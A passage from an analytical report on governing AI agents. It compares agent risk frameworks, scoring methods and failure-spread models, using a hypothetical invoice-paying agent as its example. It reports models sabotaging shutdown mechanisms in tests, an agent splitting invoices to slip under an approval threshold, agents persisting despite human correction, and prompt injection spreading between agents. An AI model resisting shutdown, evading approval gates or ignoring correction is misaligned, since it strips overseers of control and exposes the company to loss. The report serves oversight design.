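The first step is to limit access. The Berkeley profile applies the security principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its task requires. It also recommends dividing complex tasks so that one compromised agent can do only limited damage. The manufacturer follows this pattern by assigning bank records and payments to separate agents. This makes fraud harder, but a fraudster who fools the first agent may not need to fool the second, as in the case of the changed account number.

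The documents differ more on human approval. According to PPC Land, the profile calls for human approval and validation checks on any external communication. If the invoice agent writes to a supplier about one invoice in five, the clerk would have to review 2,000 messages a month, or about 95 every working day, on top of the sixty payments already under review. This would give the company a chance to catch the leaked prices, but only if the clerk read all the messages carefully. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale and reserves approval for significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. But a bank transfer of any amount is hard to reverse, so the clerk would have to approve all 10,000 payments if this were applied literally. IMDA's example of a payment threshold avoids that by letting small payments through without approval,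 even though they are hard to reverse.

To spread the work better, the profile suggests a hierarchy in which software monitors routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical cases. In lower-stakes settings, "guardian agents" may monitor other agents as the first line of defence. However, a guardian built on the same model as the agent it monitors may miss the same things. If the invoice agent misreads €1.250,00 as €1.25, its guardian could well misread it the same way.

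Monitoring depends on knowing which agent did what. The profile recommends identifiers for tracing an agent's dealings with others, and suggests linking agents to a real company or person. IMDA also wants identity management that makes actions traceable. If the manufacturer's three agents all use one accounts-payable log-in, no one can tell from the bank's records which of them changed a supplier's details. Giving each agent its own identity solves this at little cost, but may not be enough once agents start creating other agents.

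Complete logs raise a privacy problem because they also record the people who deal with the agent. The profile recommends logging only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting the logs and setting a maximum retention period. Recording less and deleting logs sooner makes incidents harder to investigate, because investigators often learn only afterwards which details mattered. For example, a company that deletes its logs after thirty days could not explain in June why the agent had stored the note from March.

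The Berkeley profile also recommends shutting an agent down automatically when it reaches systems or data outside its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold. The organisation can stop the whole agent or withdraw only some of its capabilities, and it keeps a manual shutdown method as a last resort. It should also prevent the agent from circumventing the shutdown, and investigate the cause before restarting the agent.

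The overnight double payments show how much the choice of trigger matters. Every duplicate went to an approved supplier, so a trigger based on authorised scope would never have fired. The agent made 3,000 duplicate payments, one every six seconds. A rule that stopped it after 50 payments repeating an earlier supplier, amount and invoice number would have ended the run in five minutes. To write that rule, the company would have had to anticipate duplicates, which no framework can do for it.

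| | Berkeley profile | Singapore framework | April 2026 guidance, as announced | NIST AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy levels | Six, with extra safeguards at L4 and L5 | Four levels of human involvement | No scale; deploy in increments | No scale |
| Agent identity | Identifiers, possibly linked to a company or person | Identity management and access controls | Difficulty of tracing accountability is a named risk | Inventory of systems |
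| Human approval | Checkpoints set by time, number of calls or scope; approval of external messages | Approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions; audits of the oversight itself | Human oversight | Documented oversight processes |
| Monitoring | Real-time alerts and activity logs | Gradual release with continuous monitoring | Rigorous monitoring and repeated assessment | Monitoring in production |
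| Shutdown | Automatic or manual, partial or complete; investigation before restart | A person can pause the agent or take over when the two work together | Not specified | Means to override or deactivate a system |

The four frameworks agree most closely on monitoring and on keeping people responsible, and differ most on autonomy levels. The levels on the two autonomy scales do not correspond, so a customer in Singapore learns very little from a vendor's "L3" label.

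### NIST's standards for agents

NIST has several projects meant to supply the controls that its framework leaves engineers to find. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, concerns technical standards for agents. Its control overlays are more specific, each being a selection of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. Under the framework, the manufacturer should manage the risk that its agent misuses a bank log-in, and an overlay would list the controls on accounts, permissions and logs to use for this.

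Slides from NIST's May *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) list four overlay reports, which cover predictive AI, generative AI, the development of AI systems and agentic AI (8605D). The Cyber AI Profile, the draft that Stanley wanted to keep technology-neutral, adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST had planned a January workshop to discuss that draft and report on the overlays.

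*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in the autumn by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for cases in which agents act outside their instructions during training or evaluation. On 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and possible defences, with comments open until 18 December. An assessor could use the taxonomy in the Map function to look for attacks the company had not considered, and use the incident practices in the Manage function.

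By mid-December, the incident practices had reached version 1.0, but the attack taxonomy and the new risk management framework were still drafts. A company that needed finalized guidance on agents that month had to rely largely on documents from Berkeley, Singapore or the cyber agencies.

### Whether an agent could get round the controls

Stanford Law School's critique calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents but argues that its controls would not work. The profile acknowledges that existing frameworks concentrate on the model and may be insufficient for agents. According to the critique, the profile then repeats this mistake by proposing approvals, shutdowns and limits on scope that assume an agent takes separate, reviewable actions and does not interfere with its controls. As a remedy, the critique offers the AI Life Cycle Core Principles (AILCCP), a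 catalogue of 48 controls by the same author, who has a stake in the argument.

The first criticism is that the profile's checkpoints come too late. An agent may search, retrieve data and hand work to another agent within one run, and by the time it reaches a threshold, it has already made the important decisions. The criticism is fair for thresholds based on the number of calls. The invoice agent makes six calls per invoice, so a checkpoint after 600 calls would let it pay 100 suppliers first. The AILCCP catalogue instead requires approval before any action above a defined level of risk.

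But the profile also contains such controls. In PPC Land's summary, high-risk actions trigger mandatory human review, external messages need approval, and the organisation validates an agent's plans before the agent carries them out. None of these three measures appears in the critique. Its claim that agents do not work in discrete steps suited to checkpoints also overstates the technical problem, because the scaffold can hold any single tool call. The AILCCP's own approval gate depends on this ability.

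The critique's second charge is that the profile recommends safeguards against circumventing shutdown but does not explain how they would withstand an agent working against them. The critique notes that the profile itself cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. An agent trained to finish tasks can do this without any desire to survive, because a shutdown would stop it from finishing.

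How worrying this is depends on what the agent can reach. The invoice agent has five tools, and none of them can alter the scaffold or the bank's list of valid credentials. If the finance director asks the bank to cancel the agent's credential, the agent can't pay anyone, whatever it is trying to achieve. A coding agent with permission to change the company's own software may be able to edit the shutdown code. The profile's advice to treat agents as untrusted and confine them with sandboxes and strict external limits is right, but it works only if the organisation checks that the limits really are external.

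The critique is stronger on delegation. An agent may have handed tasks and access keys to other agents before anyone stops it, and in the critique's words, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." The profile does recommend secure delegation, isolating agents' network traffic and partial shutdowns, which help contain the damage. But to stop the work completely, the company needs a current list of every agent that received a task or a key. It can avoid some of the difficulty by cancelling access at the destination. Once the bank rejects the company's payment credentials, no agent can use its copy of them. Without the bank's help, though, the company can't recall payments already sent, even with the AILCCP's control for reversing changes.

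The third charge is that fixed permissions cannot contain an agent whose scope keeps changing. The critique instead recommends a filter that compares each action with a list of approved actions, and a rehearsal that blocks any mismatch before the real run. But an approved list is also fixed in advance, and ordinary access controls already check each request as it arrives. Neither proposed control would necessarily have stopped the split invoices, because each €4,800 payment was on the approved list and a rehearsal would have matched it to a valid order. The catalogue's spending cap might have worked if the company had applied it to each supplier's weekly or monthly total.

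The split invoices show a weakness in both the profile and the AILCCP catalogue. The agent found a permitted way around the €5,000 rule without tampering with the approval gate or resisting a shutdown, and the gate kept working as designed. An organisation therefore has to ask of every safeguard whether the agent can alter it or reach its goal without triggering it. Until the organisation has answers, it should be cautious about subtracting that safeguard's effect from the inherent risk.

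### Evidence of use and of benefit

Some companies have put Singapore's recommendations into practice. Version 1.5 of the framework draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and includes case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The law firm Rajah & Tann, whose head of technology contributed to the update, says in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* that the examples should help other organisations do the same. IMDA had invited companies to submit case studies, and those that volunteer are likely to be proud of their controls, so the case studies are better evidence that the recommendations are workable than that they are widely followed.

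The resources needed to apply the Berkeley profile may limit its use. Madkour and colleagues expect risk management for agents to require considerable expertise and more resources than for general-purpose AI, and they warn that competition and the pursuit of profit may lead companies to neglect it. A developer with a safety department can compare teams of agents with single agents, but the manufacturer's IT department probably has two people who could do this, both busy working on the scaffold.

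Case studies cannot establish that a framework reduces harm, because that requires comparing how often agents fail with and without it. Serious failures are rare, so this comparison takes a long time. Suppose the invoice agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, which is one a month, and the company adopts a framework that halves the rate. It would expect 12 wrong payments in the year before and six in the year after. Even if the framework had no effect, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that six or fewer of the 18 errors fell in the second year. A single company would need several years of records to be confident of the improvement, and it would almost certainly have changed the model by then.

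## Scoring the risk of a single agent

NIST's framework calls for an organisation to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each harm, but gives no method for turning dozens of estimates into a decision about one agent. Researchers have since published rules for doing this. Some produce a list of risks that need controls, and others produce a score or a tier, such as low, medium or high risk. A method from October 2026 instead estimates how often an agent would do harm after a particular change.

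### From capabilities to controls

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) introduced the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework for central teams that oversee many agents and cannot examine each one from scratch.

An assessor starts by describing the agent's components, design and capabilities. The components are its model, tools, instructions and memory. The design covers how agents connect to one another, what each may access and how people monitor them. The capabilities are what the agent can do on its own, such as making business transactions, running code or operating a computer screen. Khoo and colleagues list thirteen capabilities and prefer to start from these rather than from tools, because different tools can do the same job, as several search products do, and one tool may allow many different actions.

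Each part of the description matches entries in a register of 46 numbered risks. The invoice agent's ability to make business transactions is linked to RISK-032 (unauthorised transactions) and RISK-033 (leaked transaction credentials). Its notes are linked to RISK-010, "poisoned memory", which covers misleading content whether an attacker plants it or someone stores it by accident. The manager's note from March, "pay on receipt of invoice", would fall under RISK-010.

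The assessor then rates each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. The organisation sets a minimum for each rating, and a risk that reaches both needs explicit controls. In a worked example, a hypothetical research agent has 38 applicable risks. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, ten reach both, and these lead to 17 controls. Some controls are compulsory, some allow adaptation, and the rest are best practice for high-risk systems. For unauthorised transactions, the options include asking a user to confirm each one, or letting the agent only propose payments while a separate program executes them. Finally, the organisation judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, and the framework has no formula for this judgement.

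Requiring both minimums can leave a severe but unlikely risk without an explicit control. The fault that sends €20 million to a stranger overnight has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in any month, so an assessor would presumably give it 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. Under the research agent's minimums, it would need no explicit control, whereas a risk rated 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood would. A company can correct this by treating every risk with an impact of 5 as relevant, however unlikely it seems.

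The register's numbering also seems inconsistent. A second worked example, a coding agent, has 48 applicable risks, two more than the register contains. The research agent's ten relevant risks include RISK-009, which the appendix rates only 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood. The risk numbers probably changed between drafts, so a company that cites them in its own records should note the register's version.

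### Twelve dimensions and a tier

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) offer a quicker method in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. (Khoo and colleagues also call their framework ARC.) The assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how much it can do without supervision, how many systems it reaches and whether anyone can undo its actions. The assessor also chooses an autonomy level from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user only watches.

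The rules for the tier are short:

- **Tier 1 (low):** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Tier 2 (medium):** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 can also lift a borderline agent into this tier.
- **Tier 3 (high):** any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is L5.

Tier 1 agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 agents also need measures such as a shutdown switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 agents need controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and possibly board approval.

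Liu and colleagues let one high score decide the tier because they think that no number of safe features should offset a dangerous one. Their example decision-support system averages only 1.42 but falls in Tier 3 because it reads regulated data. They keep the average to separate low risk from medium, but it never changes an agent's tier, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and any such score already rules out Tier 1.

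Most combinations of scores also lead to the top tier. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 531,441 combinations. Before counting autonomy levels, one of these gives Tier 1, 4,095 give Tier 2 and the remaining 99% give Tier 3. Real agents don't spread evenly over the combinations, but the paper's illustrative profiles also put four of the seven types of agent in Tier 3 and none in Tier 1.

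Coding assistants have their own extension because their output runs as software and they often have direct access to a company's systems. Liu and colleagues cite Pearce and colleagues, who found vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of the programs that GitHub's Copilot wrote in security-relevant scenarios. The extension adds a checklist of 20 capabilities, four deployment models, and 20 risk factors, including invented software packages and instructions that attackers hide in configuration files using invisible characters. The capabilities and deployment model only help the user choose suitable scores, so a tool's final tier can differ from the one expected for its deployment model. A tool that only suggests code, the simplest deployment model, should be in Tier 1 under the extension, but the worked example puts it in Tier 2 because it remembers the session and sees confidential code.

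### The invoice agent before and after an approval rule

Suppose the manufacturer's American subsidiary runs the same invoice agent, pays in dollars and has no approval rule. It is considering a rule that a clerk must approve every payment over $10,000. One reasonable set of TrustX scores would be:

| Dimension | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | Nobody reviews payments in real time; under the rule, a clerk reviews the largest |
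| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | It decides only how to handle invoices |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | 2 | Payments depend on earlier orders and delivery records |
| Action authority | 3 | 3 | It executes bank transfers |
| System reach | 3 | 3 | It connects to a bank and to suppliers |
| Blast radius | 3 | 3 | A fault could harm the whole company |
| Persistence | 3 | 3 | Its notes last for months |
| Reversibility | 3 | 3 | The company often cannot recall a transfer |
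| Control authority | 1 | 1 | It supervises no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | Prices and bank details are confidential |
| Aggregation risk | 2 | 2 | Small payments can add up to a large one |
| Data egress paths | 3 | 3 | It writes to people outside the company |
| **Total (average)** | **29 (2.42)** | **28 (2.33)** | |
| **Autonomy level** | **L5** | **L4** | |
| **Tier** | **3** | **3** | |

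The approval rule lowers one score and the autonomy level, but six dimensions still score 3, so the tier stays the same. To reach Tier 2, the subsidiary would have to remove the agent's long-term notes, its outside email and its ability to make payments, which would leave the agent able to do very little.

The rule may still be worth having. Assume that 300 of the 10,000 monthly payments exceed $10,000 and average $25,000, that the other 9,700 average $1,500, and that one payment in 10,000 goes to a fraudster. The expected loss is

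300 × $25,000 × 0.0001 + 9,700 × $1,500 × 0.0001 = $750 + $1,455 = $2,205 a month.

If the clerk catches two out of three fraudulent large payments, the $750 falls to $250 and the total falls by 23% to $1,705.

The tier determines which controls an agent needs, so there is a good reason not to lower it when the company adds a control. If the tier fell, the company could argue that the agent no longer needed that control. But this makes the tier a rough description of inherent risk, and the company has to estimate residual risk separately.

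Liu and colleagues score a typical transaction agent very differently, giving it a total of 15 and placing it in Tier 2. The agent in their example executes purchases and payments, yet they give it 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. Under their rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which alone would move the agent to Tier 3. This error suggests that busy finance departments could misapply the rubric too. Liu and colleagues also argue that US banking guidance makes Tier 2 the lowest plausible level for a customer-facing transaction agent, although they acknowledge earlier in the paper that the guidance doesn't cover agentic AI.

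### Why multiplying scores misleads

TrustX uses the highest score, and Khoo and colleagues compare impact and likelihood with separate minimums. Many other methods multiply impact by likelihood, which is a problem because ratings from 1 to 5 are usually ordinal, meaning they only give an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can give the same score to risks with very different expected losses. A likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5 give a score of 10, as do a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 2. If the first risk is a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, its expected loss is $10,000. If the second is a 50% chance of losing $1,000, its expected loss is $500, one-twentieth as much.

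Multiplying likelihood by severity can also rank two risks differently depending on how the levels are numbered. A risk with likelihood 3 and severity 4 scores 12, ahead of one with likelihood 2 and severity 5, which scores 10. If the five severity levels are renumbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they stay in the same order, but the scores become 3,000 and 20,000, which puts the second risk ahead. Both numberings are equally valid on an ordinal scale, so there is no reason to trust either ranking.

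*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) makes this objection to failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established engineering method that multiplies a severity rank from 1 to 10 by other factors. The severity scale runs from annoyances to safety failures, so it combines different kinds of effect before any multiplication.

Newer methods for agents have the same problem. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores a set of simulated financial agents by multiplying impact by autonomy, weighting the product and adding a smaller term. An agent that calculates exposure to trading partners has an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 3, and one that tidies market data has 6 and 4. Both products are 24, so the final scores are nearly equal, at 18.2 and 18.0, even though a bank would probably worry more about the first agent.

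*VITAL* (2026), a method for agents in drug development, multiplies a base score of 1 to 10 by factors for reversibility, transparency and risk to patients. An agent that applies rules has a base score of 4. If its actions are hard to reverse and its reasoning is opaque, its final score is 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, the same as for a highly autonomous agent whose actions are transparent and easy to reverse. *VITAL* partly guards against such results by setting minimum classifications, so that an agent with other dangers isn't classified too low because it appears to have low autonomy or close human oversight.

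A company that wants to combine ratings can tie them to quantities. For example, it can assign levels 1 to 5 to likelihoods of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, and to losses of $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1,000,000. Each step is a tenfold increase, so the company should add the levels, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 scores 3 + 5 = 8. A 50% chance of losing $1,000 scores 5 + 2 = 7, with 50% rounded up to level 5. The scores rank the two risks correctly, but the rounding understates the difference between them.

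### Sorting rather than measuring

Defenders of tiers reply that people use them to decide which agents to examine first, not to measure risk. A rough classification is enough for a company with 200 agents and two assessors to make that decision. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) takes this position. It multiplies a likelihood score from 1 to 3 by an impact score from 1 to 3, but uses the product only to look up a category: 1 and 2 are low, 3 and 4 are medium, and 6 and 9 are high.

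This resolves the complaint that a score of 6 isn't twice as bad as a score of 3, but not the complaint about order, because sorting is useful only if the worse risks rank higher. An unlikely disaster and a frequent nuisance both score 3 in this scheme, so the $10,000 risk and the $500 risk could get the same priority. The company could sensibly fix this by reviewing all nine combinations and putting unlikely disasters in the high category, but then it wouldn't need the multiplication.

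To sort its agents, a company also needs categories that separate them. The manufacturer's invoice, purchasing and supplier-records agents would probably all be in TrustX's Tier 3, since all three keep records or commit money. The tier would justify strict controls for each but wouldn't help the company decide where to start.

Risk matrices are tables that turn likelihood and severity into priorities. They were already popular in many industries when Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

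### Whether assessors reach the same score

Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their framework empirically. Liu and colleagues accept that users may interpret the TrustX rubric differently and get different results. Tests of other scoring schemes suggest roughly how large such differences might be.

The highest agreement between raters comes from a study of payments by AI agents. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) asked eight people from universities and industry to score 25 threats with AIVSS, a system that extends ordinary software vulnerability scores to AI. Each person rated 15 of the threats. Pairs of raters put a threat in the same severity band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.80, but with a wide confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.98. The conditions favoured agreement,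 because the raters practised on two examples first, answered 21 narrow questions about each threat instead of choosing a band, and all had the same description of the system.

Agreement was much worse in *MedSkillAudit* (2026), where two experts scored 75 skills for medical research agents without first agreeing on reference examples. They gave the same rank to 28 of the 75, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and 50.6 at most. Huang, Halak and Kang warn in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) that assessors who rely on checklists and their own judgment may interpret the same evidence differently. Their written rubric specifies which file or record to inspect before scoring a security control from 0 to 3. Under TrustX, a one-level difference in a single score, 3 instead of 2, can move an agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

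The description of an agent may affect its score more than the judgment based on that description. *AgentStripes* (2026) used panels of language models to assign maturity levels to agents. When a new panel judged the same evidence file, the level was the same in all eight cases. When both the file and the panel were different, the levels matched in only 11 of 22 cases. The samples are small, but they suggest that a company should have two people describe an agent independently before it works on how to score it, because one of them may not know, for example, that the invoice agent keeps notes.

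Simple percentages can also make agreement look better than it is. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a model rated the risk level of 57 clinical interactions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.16. This can happen when nearly every case gets the same rating. If a judge called a random 93% of cases low-risk in each of two rounds, its ratings would match about 87% of the time.

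Two assessors can agree perfectly on a score and both be wrong. The natural way to test the scores is to check whether agents with higher scores later have more incidents for the same amount of use. None of these studies made that comparison, and Huang and colleagues state that their method does not predict incident rates. Until someone makes it, a tier is a reasonable basis for deciding how much scrutiny an agent gets, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent will fail.

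### Assessing a change from the agent's own logs

A score describes an agent as it was on the day of the assessment. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment after any change to an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment, such as access to more data. They concede that a single assessment can miss gradual drift. None of their triggers would clearly prompt a new assessment because of the note that the invoice agent stored in March.

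For deliberate changes, a company may be able to replace part of the scoring with evidence. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, start from the logs that a running agent has already produced. In their main example, a second model called a monitor scores the risk of each tool call, and a gate uses the score to allow or block it. The company wants to know what a stricter gate would do before installing it. Software replays every logged run under the new rule up to the first point where the old and new rules differ. There are three possible outcomes:

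- **Agree.** The rules never differ, so the log already shows what would happen.
- **Stop.** The new rule ends the run. The company counts any harm before that point and declares in advance how it values a stopped run.
- **Continue.** The new rule refuses an action but lets the agent try something else. The log cannot show what the agent would have tried.

The chance of harm after the change is the sum of the harm in these three groups:

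P(harm) = P(harm and agree) + P(harm and stop) + P(harm and continue).

Under the $10,000 approval rule, a $3,000 payment counts as agreement. A $14,000 payment that the clerk rejects counts as a stop if the rejection ends the matter. If the agent continues after the rejection, it might ask the supplier for two smaller invoices, and this would not appear in any log from before the rule. The replay also needs a rule that software can recompute, so the subsidiary would have to assume which payments the clerk rejects.

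The procedure has five steps. The company states the proposed change and the most harm it will accept, replays the logs, and records the results for the runs that agree or stop. It then assesses the remaining runs by finding similar logged cases, rerunning them from saved copies of the system, or calculating the best and worst outcomes. Finally, it accepts the change, rejects it, or identifies what evidence is missing.

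Zhao and colleagues tested this on agents working at a command line in a sandbox, where "harm" meant breaking a declared rule, such as a ban on changing files outside the working folders. They had a log of 7,200 runs and considered two gates that let the agent retry after a refusal. The company in their scenario would accept a gate if harm was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks.

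| | Harm rate from the log alone | With reruns of blocked cases | In live runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Accept |

The 25% limit lies inside both ranges in the first column, so the log alone could not settle either decision. The reruns settled both correctly, using about half as many agent calls as a live test would have needed to do so. A simpler analysis that treated every refusal as the end of the run would have put gate 1 at 24.4% and led to its acceptance. These rates apply only to the sandbox and its rules, but Zhao and colleagues checked their predictions against what happened, and the TrustX and Agentic Risk & Capability papers include no such check.

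The log has to show at which step any harm occurred. Suppose a run has four steps with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the new gate stops anything above 0.94. The gate would stop this run at the third step. If the log records only that harm occurred at some point in the run, nobody can tell whether it happened before the gate would have stopped the run. On one set of 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% with a log that recorded harm at each step, and at most 15.9% with one that didn't.

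Their method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not anticipate the new rule. When they announced the gate in the agent's instructions, it stopped 181 of 400 runs, more than the replay had predicted. A company that writes "payments over $10,000 need approval" into the invoice agent's instructions would break the same assumption and give the agent a reason to split invoices before anyone had rejected one.

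Zhao and colleagues organised the method around six features of agents: approval gates, incomplete records, long runs, new model releases, state that agents share, and signs that someone is watching. They chose the six after reviewing 85 papers and reports. Two language models from different families coded 23 of these, along with 30 incidents from the AI Incident Database, against 20 candidate features. Zhao and colleagues kept features that came up often, that persisted despite current safeguards, and for which their method had a result. They admit that the last criterion is "partly circular", because they had designed the method around those features. The exercise therefore shows that the six are common concerns, but it doesn't show that they matter most. The candidates they left out include prompt injection and overloaded reviewers, both serious problems for the invoice agent.

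Old logs are least useful when a company replaces the model, which is the change companies make most often. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged runs, and it reproduced none of those runs. Old logs are also of little use when a company adds a tool, because they contain no calls to it. In both cases, the company has to run the changed agent on new tasks to find out what it does.

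## Estimating how failures spread between agents and systems

Scores and replayed logs cover one agent at a time, but some of the invoice agent's risk comes from the company's other agents and from suppliers' billing agents. To estimate that risk, an assessor needs to know how a failure could reach the invoice agent and how often each agent along the way would pass it on instead of catching it.

### Routes of spread

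Failures spread most simply when one agent passes an error to another as fact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, explains that a human colleague might question a strange result, but an agent typically accepts it and builds on it. The institute's follow-up report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a real case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after it. The other agents took this as proof that the list existed and searched for the contacts for four days, although people repeatedly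 told them there was no list.

Injected instructions can spread in a similar way if the hidden text also tells the agent to pass it on. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. That count does not include how many agents obeyed. Some evidence suggests that agents are more likely to be led into harm than to start it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did harm in at most 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they inherited a harmful task already under way.

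In a feedback loop, an agent's actions change its surroundings, and those changes become its new input. If the invoice agent falls behind, suppliers' billing agents send reminders. Handling the reminders takes time, so more payments are late and more reminders arrive. The best-known example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall in US share prices that temporarily erased about $1 trillion in value. The crash is evidence of how fast such loops can run, but the trading programs were not built on language models, so it doesn't show how often AI agents will create them.

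Agents can also fail together without exchanging anything if they share a model or a supplier, which is called a common-cause failure. The manufacturer's three agents run on the same model, so an update that made it misread German number notation would affect all of them on the same day. Buying from different developers may help less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce 33% on a question with three wrong options.

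The last route is delegated authority. The purchasing agent cannot make payments, but it can ask the invoice agent to make one, and the invoice agent may assume someone has approved the request. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues illustrate a related failure with a hypothetical buying agent that checks its $20,000 spending limit once, at the start of a negotiation. A day or two later, the company lowers the limit to $10,000, and the agent closes the deal above it.

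Harm can arise even when no agent malfunctions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Hammond and colleagues, divides multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that make them more likely, including network effects and unequal information. One of its case studies is the German petrol market. Research by Assad and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors after sellers there adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. An assessor who looks for a fault and then traces its effects would miss this kind of harm.

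### Chains of steps

The simplest calculation treats a task as a chain in which every step must succeed. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, this is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A 100-step task therefore fails nearly two times in three when each step is 99% reliable. The invoice agent makes only six tool calls per invoice, so at the same reliability it would process about 94% of invoices without error (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94), but nearly 600 of the 10,000 monthly invoices would still contain errors. For a 100-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to be about 99.99% reliable.

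The formula depends on the failures being independent, which they often aren't. Suppose one invoice in 100 is a smudged scan that ruins every step, and the agent handles all the others perfectly. Each step still fails 1% of the time, but 99% of invoices go through, however many steps there are. When failures cluster like this, the formula gives too low a success rate. An assessor who has complete runs should therefore count how many succeed, and use the formula only for chains that nobody has run from end to end.

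It also leaves out the repair rate, which matters as much as the original error rate in a long chain. If later steps correct half of all errors before they matter, the effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the 100-step chain succeeds 61% of the time. If they correct nine in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Agents sometimes repair one another's work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on ten subjects with three different models. Each agent received the original question and any earlier answers, then wrote an answer meant to improve on them. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent can lower the unsupported-claims score by either deleting or correcting a doubtful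 claim, so the agents may have removed errors without supplying the right answers.

Reid and colleagues cite a less encouraging study by Barrak of a team in which one agent plans, a second carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The difference may come from what the later agent knows. A model reviewing an answer about photosynthesis can draw on its training, but it has no independent knowledge of a supplier's bank account, so the invoice agent can catch a false number only by comparing it with a reliable record.

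Adding agents can therefore make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that teams' error rates are about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as those of single agents. If a single agent got 20% of tasks wrong, a team would get 22% to 26% wrong. The paper also gives a factor of 4 to 17, which measures the extra computing work that coordination failures cause rather than the increase in mistakes. On both measures, teams whose design included verification contained errors better than teams of independent agents.

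### When one failure causes several more

A chain has one path, but an agent may send the same mistake to several others. Epidemiologists describe this kind of growth with a number called R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, R is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

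Suppose each late payment leads to reminders that make 0.8 other payments late on average, so R = 0.8. One late payment then results in an average of five late payments, including the first. At R = 0.9, the average is ten. If R is 1 or more, the average total has no limit, and failures keep spreading until something else stops them, such as a shutdown or a lack of further agents to affect.

The formula can help a company decide where to focus its effort. Halving the number of first failures halves the total, while halving R from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the total by two thirds, from 5 to 1.67 per first failure.

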